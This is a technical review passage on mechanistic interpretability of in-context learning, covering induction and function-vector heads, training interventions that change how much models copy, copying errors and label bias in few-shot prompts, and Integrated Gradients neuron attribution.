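Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025, accepted at EMNLP 2026) estimated that 31.7% of the tokens in their models' training text completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. When they recalculated the token-loss difference using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th, the sudden jump disappeared. This is strong evidence that the jump mostly reflects models learning to copy. Olsson and colleagues could therefore be right about their own measure even if the hypothesis fails for few-shot learning.

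### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, another possible mechanism for in-context learning. Earlier work had found that some attention heads produce a compact representation of the task shown in the demonstrations. If researchers extract this representation and add it to the residual stream on a different prompt, the model will often do the task without useful demonstrations. An activation with this property is called a task vector. A function vector is a task vector built from the outputs of attention heads, and the heads that supply it are called function-vector heads.

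To find them, take a task such as naming a country's capital. First average a head's output over many correct prompts for that task, and call the average $\bar{a}$. Then shuffle the labels, so that Greece might be paired with Beijing and China with Athens, and run the model on the result. Finally, replace the head's output with $\bar{a}$ and see how much the correct answer gains:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

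Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A head scores well if its usual output on the task helps the model give the right answer when the demonstrations are useless.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by one score had no heads in common with the top 2% by the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were related, because in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads were at around the same percentiles for function-vector score.

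Because of this relationship, removing the top induction heads might lower accuracy because some of them also carried a function vector. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran each ablation twice, once on the top heads by one score and once leaving out any that were also in the top 2% by the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt.

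In the first version, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. In the second, removing induction heads had less effect, and in models with more than a billion parameters it hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of heads mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap between them widened with model size.

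But removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters. The same ablations on the same models therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how one defines in-context learning.

These experiments test whether the heads are necessary, and the comparison is slightly uneven. The function-vector score measures how much a head helps on few-shot tasks, while the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. One would therefore expect heads chosen by the function-vector score to matter more on few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing them on others, but four of the test tasks were variants of tasks from the same collection. But the uneven selection can't explain why removing induction heads did no more damage than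 removing random ones.

Leaving out the heads that rank highly on both scores creates a second difficulty. When the model keeps those heads and performs well, they could be helping through induction, through the function vector or through both. So the result shows that the model can perform well without the induction heads that have low function-vector scores, but not that matching and copying contribute nothing.

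Yin and Steinhardt also tested sufficiency. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads for a task, then added the result to the residual stream a third of the way through the model while it processed a prompt with shuffled labels. In most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

If these results apply to the vowel prompt, function-vector heads would represent something like "count the vowels". That would be consistent with Ali and colleagues' claim that a model can copy less and do better on few-shot tasks.

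### Training a model to copy less

Ablation shows what a finished model uses, but not whether it needed induction heads earlier in training to develop a better mechanism. Şahin and colleagues addressed this by training models with much less incentive to copy. They call the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

Take the text "Tomas Ruiz arrived. Tomas Ruiz sat down." An induction head could predict the second "Ruiz", since "Tomas Ruiz" has occurred before. Hapax leaves that token in the text but drops it from the training loss, so the model gets no reward for predicting it. The second "Tomas" still counts, because its first occurrence didn't follow a full stop. In symbols, the loss is

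$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hapax}} = -\frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{t \in U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $U$ is the set of positions at which the pair $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$ has not occurred earlier in the context.

Şahin and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax. After training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the normal model's. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them in a sudden spike early in training. Only one head in the Hapax model did, and its score rose gradually. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token.

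Dropping almost a third of the tokens from the loss also means less training. To test whether this explained the result, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model that dropped the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, it continued random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, against 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for Hapax, so the choice of tokens was responsible for Hapax's low accuracy. They didn't continue this control to the end of training, when Hapax's copying had probably recovered somewhat.

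They then gave the models 5-shot prompts for 34 tasks that call for an answer to be produced instead of picked out of the question, such as translating a word or naming a capital. In some of these tasks there are few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the demonstrations by chance. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which no demonstration had the same answer as the question. Accuracy is in percent:

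| Task | Normal, answer may appear | Hapax, answer may appear | Normal, answer never appears | Hapax, answer never appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Present to past tense | 55.3 | 78.2 | 55.3 | 78.2 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Word length | 7.7 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 15.4 |
| Sentiment | 64.6 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 36.8 |

When the answer could appear, Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference. When it couldn't, Hapax did better on 26 of 28. Both models began to improve on the second version at about the same point in training. Hapax still developed function-vector heads and concept heads, and removing the function-vector heads hurt its performance.

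The experiment shows that few-shot learning on these tasks, at this model size, doesn't need strong induction heads or a sudden phase change to develop. The model kept some ability to copy, however, so the experiment doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction.

The 26 wins out of 28 also need careful interpretation, because Hapax removes the reward for copying and also, in effect, rewards not copying. When a token recurs, only continuations that have not followed it before count towards the loss, so a model can lower its loss by learning to avoid the earlier ones. Similarly, the answer in the second version of the test is never one of the labels shown. The Hapax model's higher scores there may partly come from ruling out those labels, which would also explain why its accuracy on sentiment more than doubled when the correct label was missing from the demonstrations.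 But a bias against repetition can't by itself produce the past tense of a verb, so the model had clearly learned to do some of the tasks.

A stricter version of Hapax also dropped tokens that similar pairs could predict, such as "National" with and without a space before it. It removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss and lowered accuracy on random repetition by 89%. Average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% when the answer could appear and 12.8% when it couldn't, both below the normal model. Şahin and colleagues regard this version as a stress test because it also removes useful training signal unrelated to copying. These figures don't separate the effect of reduced copying from the effect of removing that other signal.

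The main comparison uses one training run for each condition. Two more pairs of runs with different random seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, below 10% for most translation tasks, so the results provide little evidence about the more demanding in-context learning that larger models can do.

One of the failed methods that Şahin and colleagues tried before Hapax added a penalty to the loss whenever heads attended to the positions that induction heads normally attend to. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model could still repeat random sequences because it had learned to read the information from a neighbouring position. A low prefix-matching score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has stopped copying.

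### Training a model to copy more

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether stronger induction heads are sufficient to improve few-shot learning. Their method, Bi-Induct, adds snippets to the training data that a model can predict only by copying. In the first condition, each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. In the second, the repeat ran backwards, and in the third, each snippet's direction was random.

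At the start of training, each ordinary text had a 50% chance of having a snippet placed before it, and this chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters in each condition and compared them with models trained only on ordinary text, using the same number of training steps and amount of computation.

On standard benchmarks, the snippets made almost no difference. The best Bi-Induct model of each size averaged 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3, against 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2 for ordinary training. On 19 simpler 10-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, Bi-Induct and ordinary models performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but the ordinary model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters. Bi-Induct models were also worse at predicting ordinary text at every size.

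Sabry and Belz conclude that their method reliably increases induction activity without reliably improving few-shot learning. Their measurements show the increase in induction activity only in the smaller models. At 0.13 billion parameters, five heads had a positive induction score with the best Bi-Induct variant, against three with ordinary training, and at 0.5 billion the figures were eight and seven. At 1 billion, six heads had a positive score with Bi-Induct and twelve without it. The largest model therefore doesn't show the effect of more induction activity, because it had less in this comparison. The snippets also replaced some ordinary text, which could have reduced performance for reasons unrelated to induction.

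They next ablated the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score, and separately the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in average score on the 19 simpler tasks, relative to the intact model, for ordinary training and for the version of Bi-Induct with forward copying:

| Model size | Ordinary: induction heads | Ordinary: random heads | Bi-Induct: induction heads | Bi-Induct: random heads |
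| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing the highest-scoring heads hurt every model more than removing random ones, and it hurt the ordinary models most. Sabry and Belz suggest that practice with snippets creates several heads that can stand in for one another, while ordinary training leaves the same work to a few. If so, a model that practiced with snippets would have more of these heads but depend less on any one of them.

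Two differences in design may explain why the necessity result seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt. Sabry and Belz did not exclude induction heads that also carry function vectors from removal. When Yin and Steinhardt didn't exclude them either, they too found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads. Some of Sabry and Belz's tasks also require the model to pick out an item from the prompt, which copying should help with.

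The rule for selecting heads is also loose. With 12 to 24 heads per layer, 2% is less than one head, so the rule takes the highest-scoring head in each layer, however low the score. In the smallest ordinary model, this selects 12 heads, only three of which had a positive induction score. Much of the 22.6% drop could therefore come from heads that did little or no induction. The 17% improvement from removing random heads also suggests that the measurements at this size are noisy.

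### Where models do depend on copying

Copying matters a great deal for tasks whose answer has to come from the question. On a task that required choosing the first of three words, the normal model of Şahin and colleagues was right 94.9% of the time and the Hapax model 19.1%. Among tasks of this kind where the two models differed significantly, Hapax did worse on all but one.

Copying can also account for success on tasks that seem to require more. The normal model classified sentiment with 64.6% accuracy when the correct label could appear in the demonstrations, but with only 2.7% accuracy when it couldn't. On a task of matching musicians to instruments, with only four possible answers, accuracy fell from 23.9% to zero. The model had mostly been choosing among the labels in the demonstrations rather than working out the task.

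The second figure probably exaggerates the failure. If the answer in every demonstration is "negative", the prompt doesn't show that the other permitted answer is "positive" and not "good" or "favourable". Even so, a model that could do the task and had no tendency to copy should have produced "positive" more often than this. The Hapax model scored 36.8% on the same prompts.

Removing just two previous-token heads reduced the normal model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the Hapax model tolerated the same ablation better. This is more direct evidence that the normal model might need the induction circuit, because these heads are the first half of that circuit. But previous-token heads also have other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word split into several tokens, so the experiment doesn't establish that the normal model needs them for induction.

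Induction heads may also help a model develop function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, well before the function-vector heads did, and then continued to improve. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later declined. They found no heads that changed from function-vector heads to induction heads.

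Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. Learning induction first could make the more complex mechanism easier to learn. Alternatively, these heads could keep performing both functions, with their induction scores falling as their attention is divided among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt think the second explanation fits less well with their finding that function-vector heads without high induction scores are still important. The observations are correlational either way, and the Hapax results limit what can be concluded from them. Function-vector heads developed in Hapax even though only one head ever reached a high prefix-matching score, so if induction does help the model learn the later mechanism, a weak form of it seems to be enough.

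## What is a copying error, and how often do models make one?

Ali and colleagues count an answer as a copying error if it is wrong and is also one of the labels in the prompt. If $S$ is the set of labels in the demonstrations, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer, the definition is

$$\hat{y} \neq y^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y} \in S$$

After "Dolphin → 2, Beautiful → 5, Octopus →", the answers "2" and "5" are copying errors, "4" is an ordinary error, and "3" is correct.

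This definition considers only the outcome, so it can include a wrong answer that matches a label by accident, and it leaves out copying that happens to give the right answer. The sentiment results of Şahin and colleagues suggest that such copying can be common.

Ali and colleagues hypothesise that the same few copying neurons trigger these errors across different tasks. They also suggest that such errors might be common because training discourages unlikely outputs, which makes repeating an answer from the prompt a "safer" failure than producing a new answer that may be wrong. None of their experiments tests this conjecture. Training could also encourage copying more directly, since copying lowers the loss on repetitive text regardless of the model's uncertainty about the answer.

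### Vowel counting

To measure how common copying errors are, Ali and colleagues ran nine models on vowel counting and divided the number of copying errors by the total number of errors. The table gives their results in percent, and the bottom row adds a chance level.

| Model | 1 shot | 2 shots | 3 shots | 4 shots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 94 | 57 | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 85 | 43 | 71 | 81 |
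| Bloom 560M | 75 | 39 | 58 | 69 |
| Bloom 1.1B | 99 | 68 | 78 | 91 |
| OPT 125M | 80 | 66 | 69 | 68 |
| OPT 350M | 23 | 78 | 81 | 87 |
| OPT 1.3B | 95 | 38 | 68 | 80 |
| OPT 2.7B | 94 | 44 | 62 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84 | 50 | 69 | 79 |
| *Chance, if wrong answers spread evenly* | 14 | 29 | 43 | 57 |

The words have between one and eight vowels, so each question has seven wrong answers. If the $n$ demonstrations have different labels and none matches the question's correct answer, $n$ of the seven wrong answers are in the prompt. A model that picks a wrong answer without regard to the labels will therefore match one of them with probability $n/7$, which is the chance level.

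Every result in the table is above this chance level. At one shot, eight of the models exceed it by 61 to 84 percentage points, and OPT 350M by only 8. The margins are 9 to 49 points at two shots, 15 to 38 at three and 11 to 33 at four. The four-shot shares are high partly because chance alone would account for more than half of all errors.

One can also estimate how many errors are left after allowing for accidental matches. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the errors come from copying and that the rest spread evenly over the wrong answers. The observed share $r$ is then

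$$r = c + (1 - c)\,\frac{n}{7}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{r - n/7}{1 - n/7}$$

For Llama 3 8B, this gives 81% at one shot, 30% at two, 46% at three and 51% at four.

These estimates depend on the range of answers. Few words have seven or eight vowels, so both the labels and the model's guesses may cluster around small numbers, which would produce more accidental matches. (If only the labels or only the guesses cluster, and the other is evenly spread, the chance level stays at $n/7$.) In the extreme case where only the numbers 1 to 5 occur, all equally often, the chance levels rise to 25, 50, 75 and 100%. Only four models would then exceed chance at two shots, two at three shots and none at four.

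The chance level would be lower if labels sometimes repeated or included the correct answer, because fewer wrong answers would be available to match. Ali and colleagues state that the labels are distinct and exclude the correct answer, but only for the two-shot prompts they used to find copying neurons. The chance level would also be lower if a model sometimes answered "0", "12" or a word.

The one-shot results are the hardest to explain as coincidence, since eight of the nine models would exceed even the 25% level by at least 50 points. But a single demonstration barely specifies the task. The prompt "Dolphin → 2, Octopus →" gives little evidence of what the number means, so repeating "2" is a reasonable guess. These errors therefore don't show that the model inferred the rule and then failed to apply it.

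A better way to estimate the chance level would be to check how often each wrong answer appears among the labels of other, randomly chosen prompts. Any preference the models have for small numbers would affect this rate too, so a higher match rate with the labels in the prompt the model was given would show that those labels had influenced the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, the largest model in the table, the share of errors that are copying errors is within four points of the nine-model average at every number of shots. These shares don't support Ali and colleagues' description of copying errors as a problem particularly for smaller models, though larger models may still make fewer copying errors because they make fewer errors of any kind. All the shares come from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

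### Letters, words and objects

Tasks with many possible answers give clearer evidence because a wrong answer is less likely to match a label in the prompt by chance. Ali and colleagues report that most errors by GPT-2 Small, Bloom 560M and OPT 1.3B were copying errors on three such tasks: putting a letter in lower case, making a noun plural and adding "-ing" to a verb. For letters, wrong answers spread evenly over the alphabet would match a label only 4% of the time with one example in the prompt and 16% with four. For nouns and verbs, the chance of a match is close to zero.

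GPT-2 Small was wrong on 57% of the "-ing" questions even with four demonstrations. If most of those errors were copies, the model repeated a demonstration's answer on more than a quarter of the questions.

Copying errors made up a much smaller share of errors on object counting, which asks how many objects a sentence mentions. The task comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were difficult for language models. With one to four demonstrations, copying errors accounted for 10, 16, 19 and 24% of Llama 3 8B's errors. The same model's shares on vowel counting were 50 to 84%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Ali and colleagues that copying errors occur at similar rates across tasks.

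Accidental matches could explain most of the object-counting figures. Ali and colleagues don't give the range of correct answers, so one can't calculate the chance level. But if there were 18 equally likely answers, chance would produce shares of 6, 12, 18 and 24%, which are close to the observed shares.

### When every error counts as copying

In tasks with few classes, the definition can count errors that copying did not cause. SST-2, one of the datasets Ali and colleagues use, consists of sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. If the prompt contains an example of each, both possible answers are in $S$. Any wrong answer that names a class then counts as a copying error, even if the model did not use the demonstrations and just misclassified the sentence.

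Ali and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with balanced demonstrations, half positive and half negative, to check that their method wasn't merely correcting an imbalance in the prompts. With two demonstrations, the unmodified model was right 88.1% of the time. If the remaining answers all named a class, every error counts as a copying error, whatever its cause, because both labels appeared in the prompt. Balancing the labels rules out a majority label as the cause, but it can't separate copying from misjudging the sentiment.

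One such cause is a preference for a particular word. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters prompts with alternating labels. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, generate text from left to right, and the other three are diffusion models. Guo and Yuan tried 20 pairs of label words, some that fitted the task and some arbitrary, and asked 200 questions in each condition, half from each class.

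With eight demonstrations labelled "positive" or "negative", four of the five models answered "positive" about 90% of the time. Since only half the sentences were positive, at least 38% of each model's answers were wrong, and nearly all of those errors repeated a label from the prompt. With the labels "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" every time.

Guo and Yuan then removed the demonstrations and measured which label each model already favoured. Their measure is the log-odds of the two label words for a question $x$:

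$$\text{sep}(x) = \log \frac{P(w_+ \mid x)}{P(w_- \mid x)}$$

In 33 of the 45 cases where a model had collapsed onto one label, it already favoured that label without any demonstrations. Chance alone would produce a match in about half the cases, so a prior preference is a plausible cause of many of these collapses, but not all. Sometimes the demonstrations caused the bias. The diffusion model iLLaDA favoured "safe" without demonstrations but answered "unsafe" to every question once it had at least four, in any order.

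In another test, Guo and Yuan averaged the log-odds over a batch of questions and subtracted that average from each question's log-odds. This restored the balance between the labels in all 45 collapsed conditions and accuracy in 36. So in most of these conditions the model could still tell the two classes apart, but a constant preference for one label hid the distinction. Correcting that preference would reduce "copying errors" even if no copying mechanism had caused them.

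The difficulty also arises in tasks with more classes when the prompt is long enough to include every label. Rostami (2026) found in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* that the model Qwen2-VL-2B sorted images into four categories with 94% accuracy without demonstrations. With 64 correctly labelled demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 38%, although it still gave valid labels. If the demonstrations included all four labels, every wrong label it gave was a copying error.

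Yet Rostami attributes this collapse to a failure to combine image and text information, which a high rate of copying errors would not have revealed. In several models, training a small add-on to the early and middle layers and the part that connects images to text fixed the problem, but training an add-on of the same size in the late layers did not.

### Evidence that labels influence answers

To show that labels influence answers, an experimenter has to change the labels and see whether the answers change. Researchers have known of such effects for some time. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), which studies text length as a statistical bias in the demonstrations, credits a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues with identifying three other biases: towards the most frequent label in the prompt, towards the most recent one and towards common words. *Surprise Calibration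 for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) groups the first two as contextual bias and treats a model's own preference for certain words separately. Only contextual bias depends on which labels the prompt contains.

*BiasICL* (2025) tested the majority-label effect on medical images. It kept the number of demonstrations fixed and increased the proportion with a positive label, such as a malignant skin lesion. The models gave the positive answer more often as that proportion rose, and the increase was mostly near-linear. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of language models, measured the same bias with four-shot SST-2 prompts and found it weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models.

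Being larger didn't help models on a more extreme version of the test. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) asked six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters to classify descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models classified dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. The 8-billion-parameter model scored zero. In one test, replacing the last "cat" demonstration with a correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from zero to 100%, but putting it first made no difference.

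These prompts are ambiguous, however, because eight examples with the answer "cat" are also good evidence that the answer is always "cat". A four-way version of the task avoids this problem and more closely resembles vowel counting. Liu used "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels in the demonstrations, left out "dog", and then asked about a dog. With balanced labels that included "dog", accuracy was 78 to 92% for the three models tested. Without "dog", it was 1% for Pythia 1B, 44% for Llama 3.2 1B and 46% for Qwen3 8B. The models could do the task when the label was available, so its absence from the prompt must have caused much of the drop.

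Liu interprets this to mean that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of possible answers. The two larger models still gave the missing answer almost half the time, which suggests a strong bias rather than a strict limit.

Liu also looked for the components responsible for the bias, using the two-way task with "cat" as the only label. In Pythia 1B, replacing the attention outputs of three layers with those from a prompt with correct labels restored 98% of the lost probability of "dog". The attention block alone restored 48% in layer 7 and 42% in layer 11, while the MLP restored 6% and about zero. The bias in this model therefore depended much more on the information attention heads moved from the prompt than on the neurons in those two layers.

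## How does Integrated Gradients score a neuron, and what can it miss?

Ali and colleagues searched for copying neurons with a modified form of Integrated Gradients (IG). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG to divide a network's output among its inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Later researchers adapted IG to neurons in several ways, and these versions can give the same neuron very different scores.

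### Adding up gradients

IG compares the actual input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image. The calculation moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way. The score for input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

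Here $F$ is the target, the output quantity whose change the method divides among the inputs. The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the difference between input $i$'s actual and baseline values.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a network that has a single input and computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, and a method that relies on it gives the input no credit. Yet moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. With a baseline of 0, IG gives

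$$(2 - 0) \int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 2 \times 0.5 = 1$$

because the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second.

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point, so it takes $m$ evenly spaced points and uses a Riemann sum:

$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i')\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, this gives 0.8 in the example, since two of the five points fall on the slope.

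IG also has a property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to the total change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of every input's gradient times its movement, so the scores add up to the total change in output. Researchers can use this property, called completeness, to check their calculation. If the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, they need more steps. A correct total doesn't guarantee that they used enough steps, because errors in individual scores can cancel out.

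Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly from such properties because they had found that experiments couldn't distinguish a faulty attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input. They also claimed that their properties singled out IG among a broad class of methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but that other sets of axioms do single out IG. These proofs cover how IG divides a change among inputs, but not which change a researcher should divide or how to extend the method to neurons.

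### From inputs to neurons

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended IG to hidden units with a measure called conductance. It keeps the path from the baseline input to the actual input, but counts only the part of the effect that passes through a given neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a neuron's total conductance equals a simpler expression that is much easier to compute:

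$$\text{Cond}(y) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

At each point on the path, Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient with respect to the neuron's activation $y$ by the rate at which $y$ is changing.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares conductance with two versions of Integrated Gradients that recent work has used more often. IG-inputs, from Hanna and colleagues, also follows the path between inputs, but it averages the gradient and then multiplies by the total change in the neuron's activation. IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues, keeps the input fixed and moves the neuron's activation directly from a baseline value to its actual value.

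A small invented network shows how much these can differ. It has one input, which moves from 0 to 1, and two neurons whose product is the output. Neuron $u$ always equals the input. Neuron $y$ stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The output goes from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score of $y$ | Score of $u$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conductance | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
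| IG-activations, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The gradient with respect to $y$ equals $u$. Conductance counts that gradient only in the second half of the path, where $y$ changes and $u$ averages 0.75. IG-inputs averages $u$ over the whole path, including the half where $y$ doesn't change, and gets 0.5. IG-activations changes $y$ from 0 to 1 while holding $u$ at 1, so the gradient is 1 throughout.

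Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of the three. They describe IG-inputs as a misspecified version of it that works well only if the neuron changes at a fairly constant rate. They also point out that versions of IG adapted to internal components may not satisfy the original axioms. Even conductance adds up to the full change only when all the information has to pass through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each MLP layer, so the conductances of that layer's neurons may not add up to the full change.

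### One neuron alone or many together

When the baseline is zero and only one neuron moves, IG-activations has a simple meaning. Let $g(t)$ be the target when the neuron has activation $t$ and the rest of the model runs as usual, with later components responding to the change. If the neuron's actual activation is $n$, its score is

$$n \int_0^1 g'(\alpha n)\, d\alpha = \int_0^n g'(t)\, dt = g(n) - g(0)$$

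The neuron's Integrated Gradients score is the target's value in the normal run minus its value with the neuron set to zero, which is exactly the effect of ablating the neuron. The path the neuron takes from zero to its normal value does not affect the score.

This version adds no information beyond ablation when it is calculated exactly for one neuron. It also takes more compute, because ten steps need ten runs and ablation needs one. It saves compute when it moves many neurons at once, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for all of them, but moving them together also changes what the scores measure.

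Suppose two neurons have activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and the output is $f = \min(1, a + b)$. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the full output. If $a$ moves from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1, the output stays at 1, so the gradient and score for $a$ are both 0. The same is true of $b$. If both move together, with $a = b = \alpha$, the output is $2\alpha$ until it reaches its limit at $\alpha = 0.5$. Each gradient is 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so each neuron scores 0.5.

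The scores from joint scaling add up to 1, the effect of ablating both neurons. However, joint scaling can still give no credit to an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$. As both rise from zero in proportion, $a$ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit and $b$ gets none, although setting $b$ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. An alternative from economics averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on, and gives each 0.5. The researchers call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

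| Output | Activations $a$, $b$ | Scores when each moves alone | Scores when both move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\min(1, a + b)$ | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $ab$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| $\min(a, b)$ | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Joint scaling also reveals redundancy only among neurons that are scaled together, and researchers often scale one layer at a time. If $a$ is in layer 5 and $b$ is in layer 20, $b$ still produces the full output when layer 5 is scaled, and $a$ still produces it when layer 20 is scaled, so both neurons score 0 again.

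How much this matters depends on how redundant the network is. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, each a group of neurons that detects the same pattern across the image. On average, ablating 3.7 filters with high conductance was enough to change the classifier's answer, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. Another method averages gradients without multiplying by the change in activation. Ablating the ten filters it ranked highest changed the answer for only five images. In a text classifier trained on reviews, a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction, which the researchers interpreted as redundancy.

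Dhamdhere and colleagues also compared the scores with the effects of ablating filters one at a time. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance and 0.92 for gradient times activation. They argue that this test artificially favours gradient times activation, because ablating a single filter is much like taking a gradient with a large step. The test also covered only the ten filters that each method ranked highest on an image, so it can't detect important filters that a method ranked lower.

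Conductance did better on a different test. The researchers used each method to choose five filters for sorting images into five classes, then trained a new classifier on those filters alone. Averaged over four such tasks, accuracy was 69% with conductance and 57% with gradient times activation. The advantage shrank to about three percentage points with 20 filters. These results support using conductance to find a small set of informative units, but they come from an image network much smaller than current language models.

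A high score also doesn't show what the neuron does. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) applied Neuron Integrated Gradients, Shrikumar and colleagues' equivalent of conductance, to models that judge how well a document matches a search query. They note that the method measures a neuron's importance but doesn't identify its role, so they added ablations and an analysis of attention patterns to investigate the role. On the vowel prompt, a neuron could make "2" more likely by copying it from the demonstration, by favouring digits in general or by recognising the arrow format. The choice of target can help distinguish these possibilities.

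### How the target changes the ranking

Suppose that the model wrongly copies "2" when the correct answer is "3", and that two neurons, A and B, influence both probabilities. These figures are invented:

| Condition | Probability of "2" | Probability of "3" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both neurons active | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Without A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Without B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

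If the target is the probability of the copied answer, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.06, so A looks like the stronger copying neuron. But A raises the correct answer's probability by the same amount, so it might simply favour digits. If the target is the copied answer's probability minus the correct answer's, A scores 0 and B scores 0.12. B now ranks first because it raises the copied answer's probability and lowers the correct answer's.

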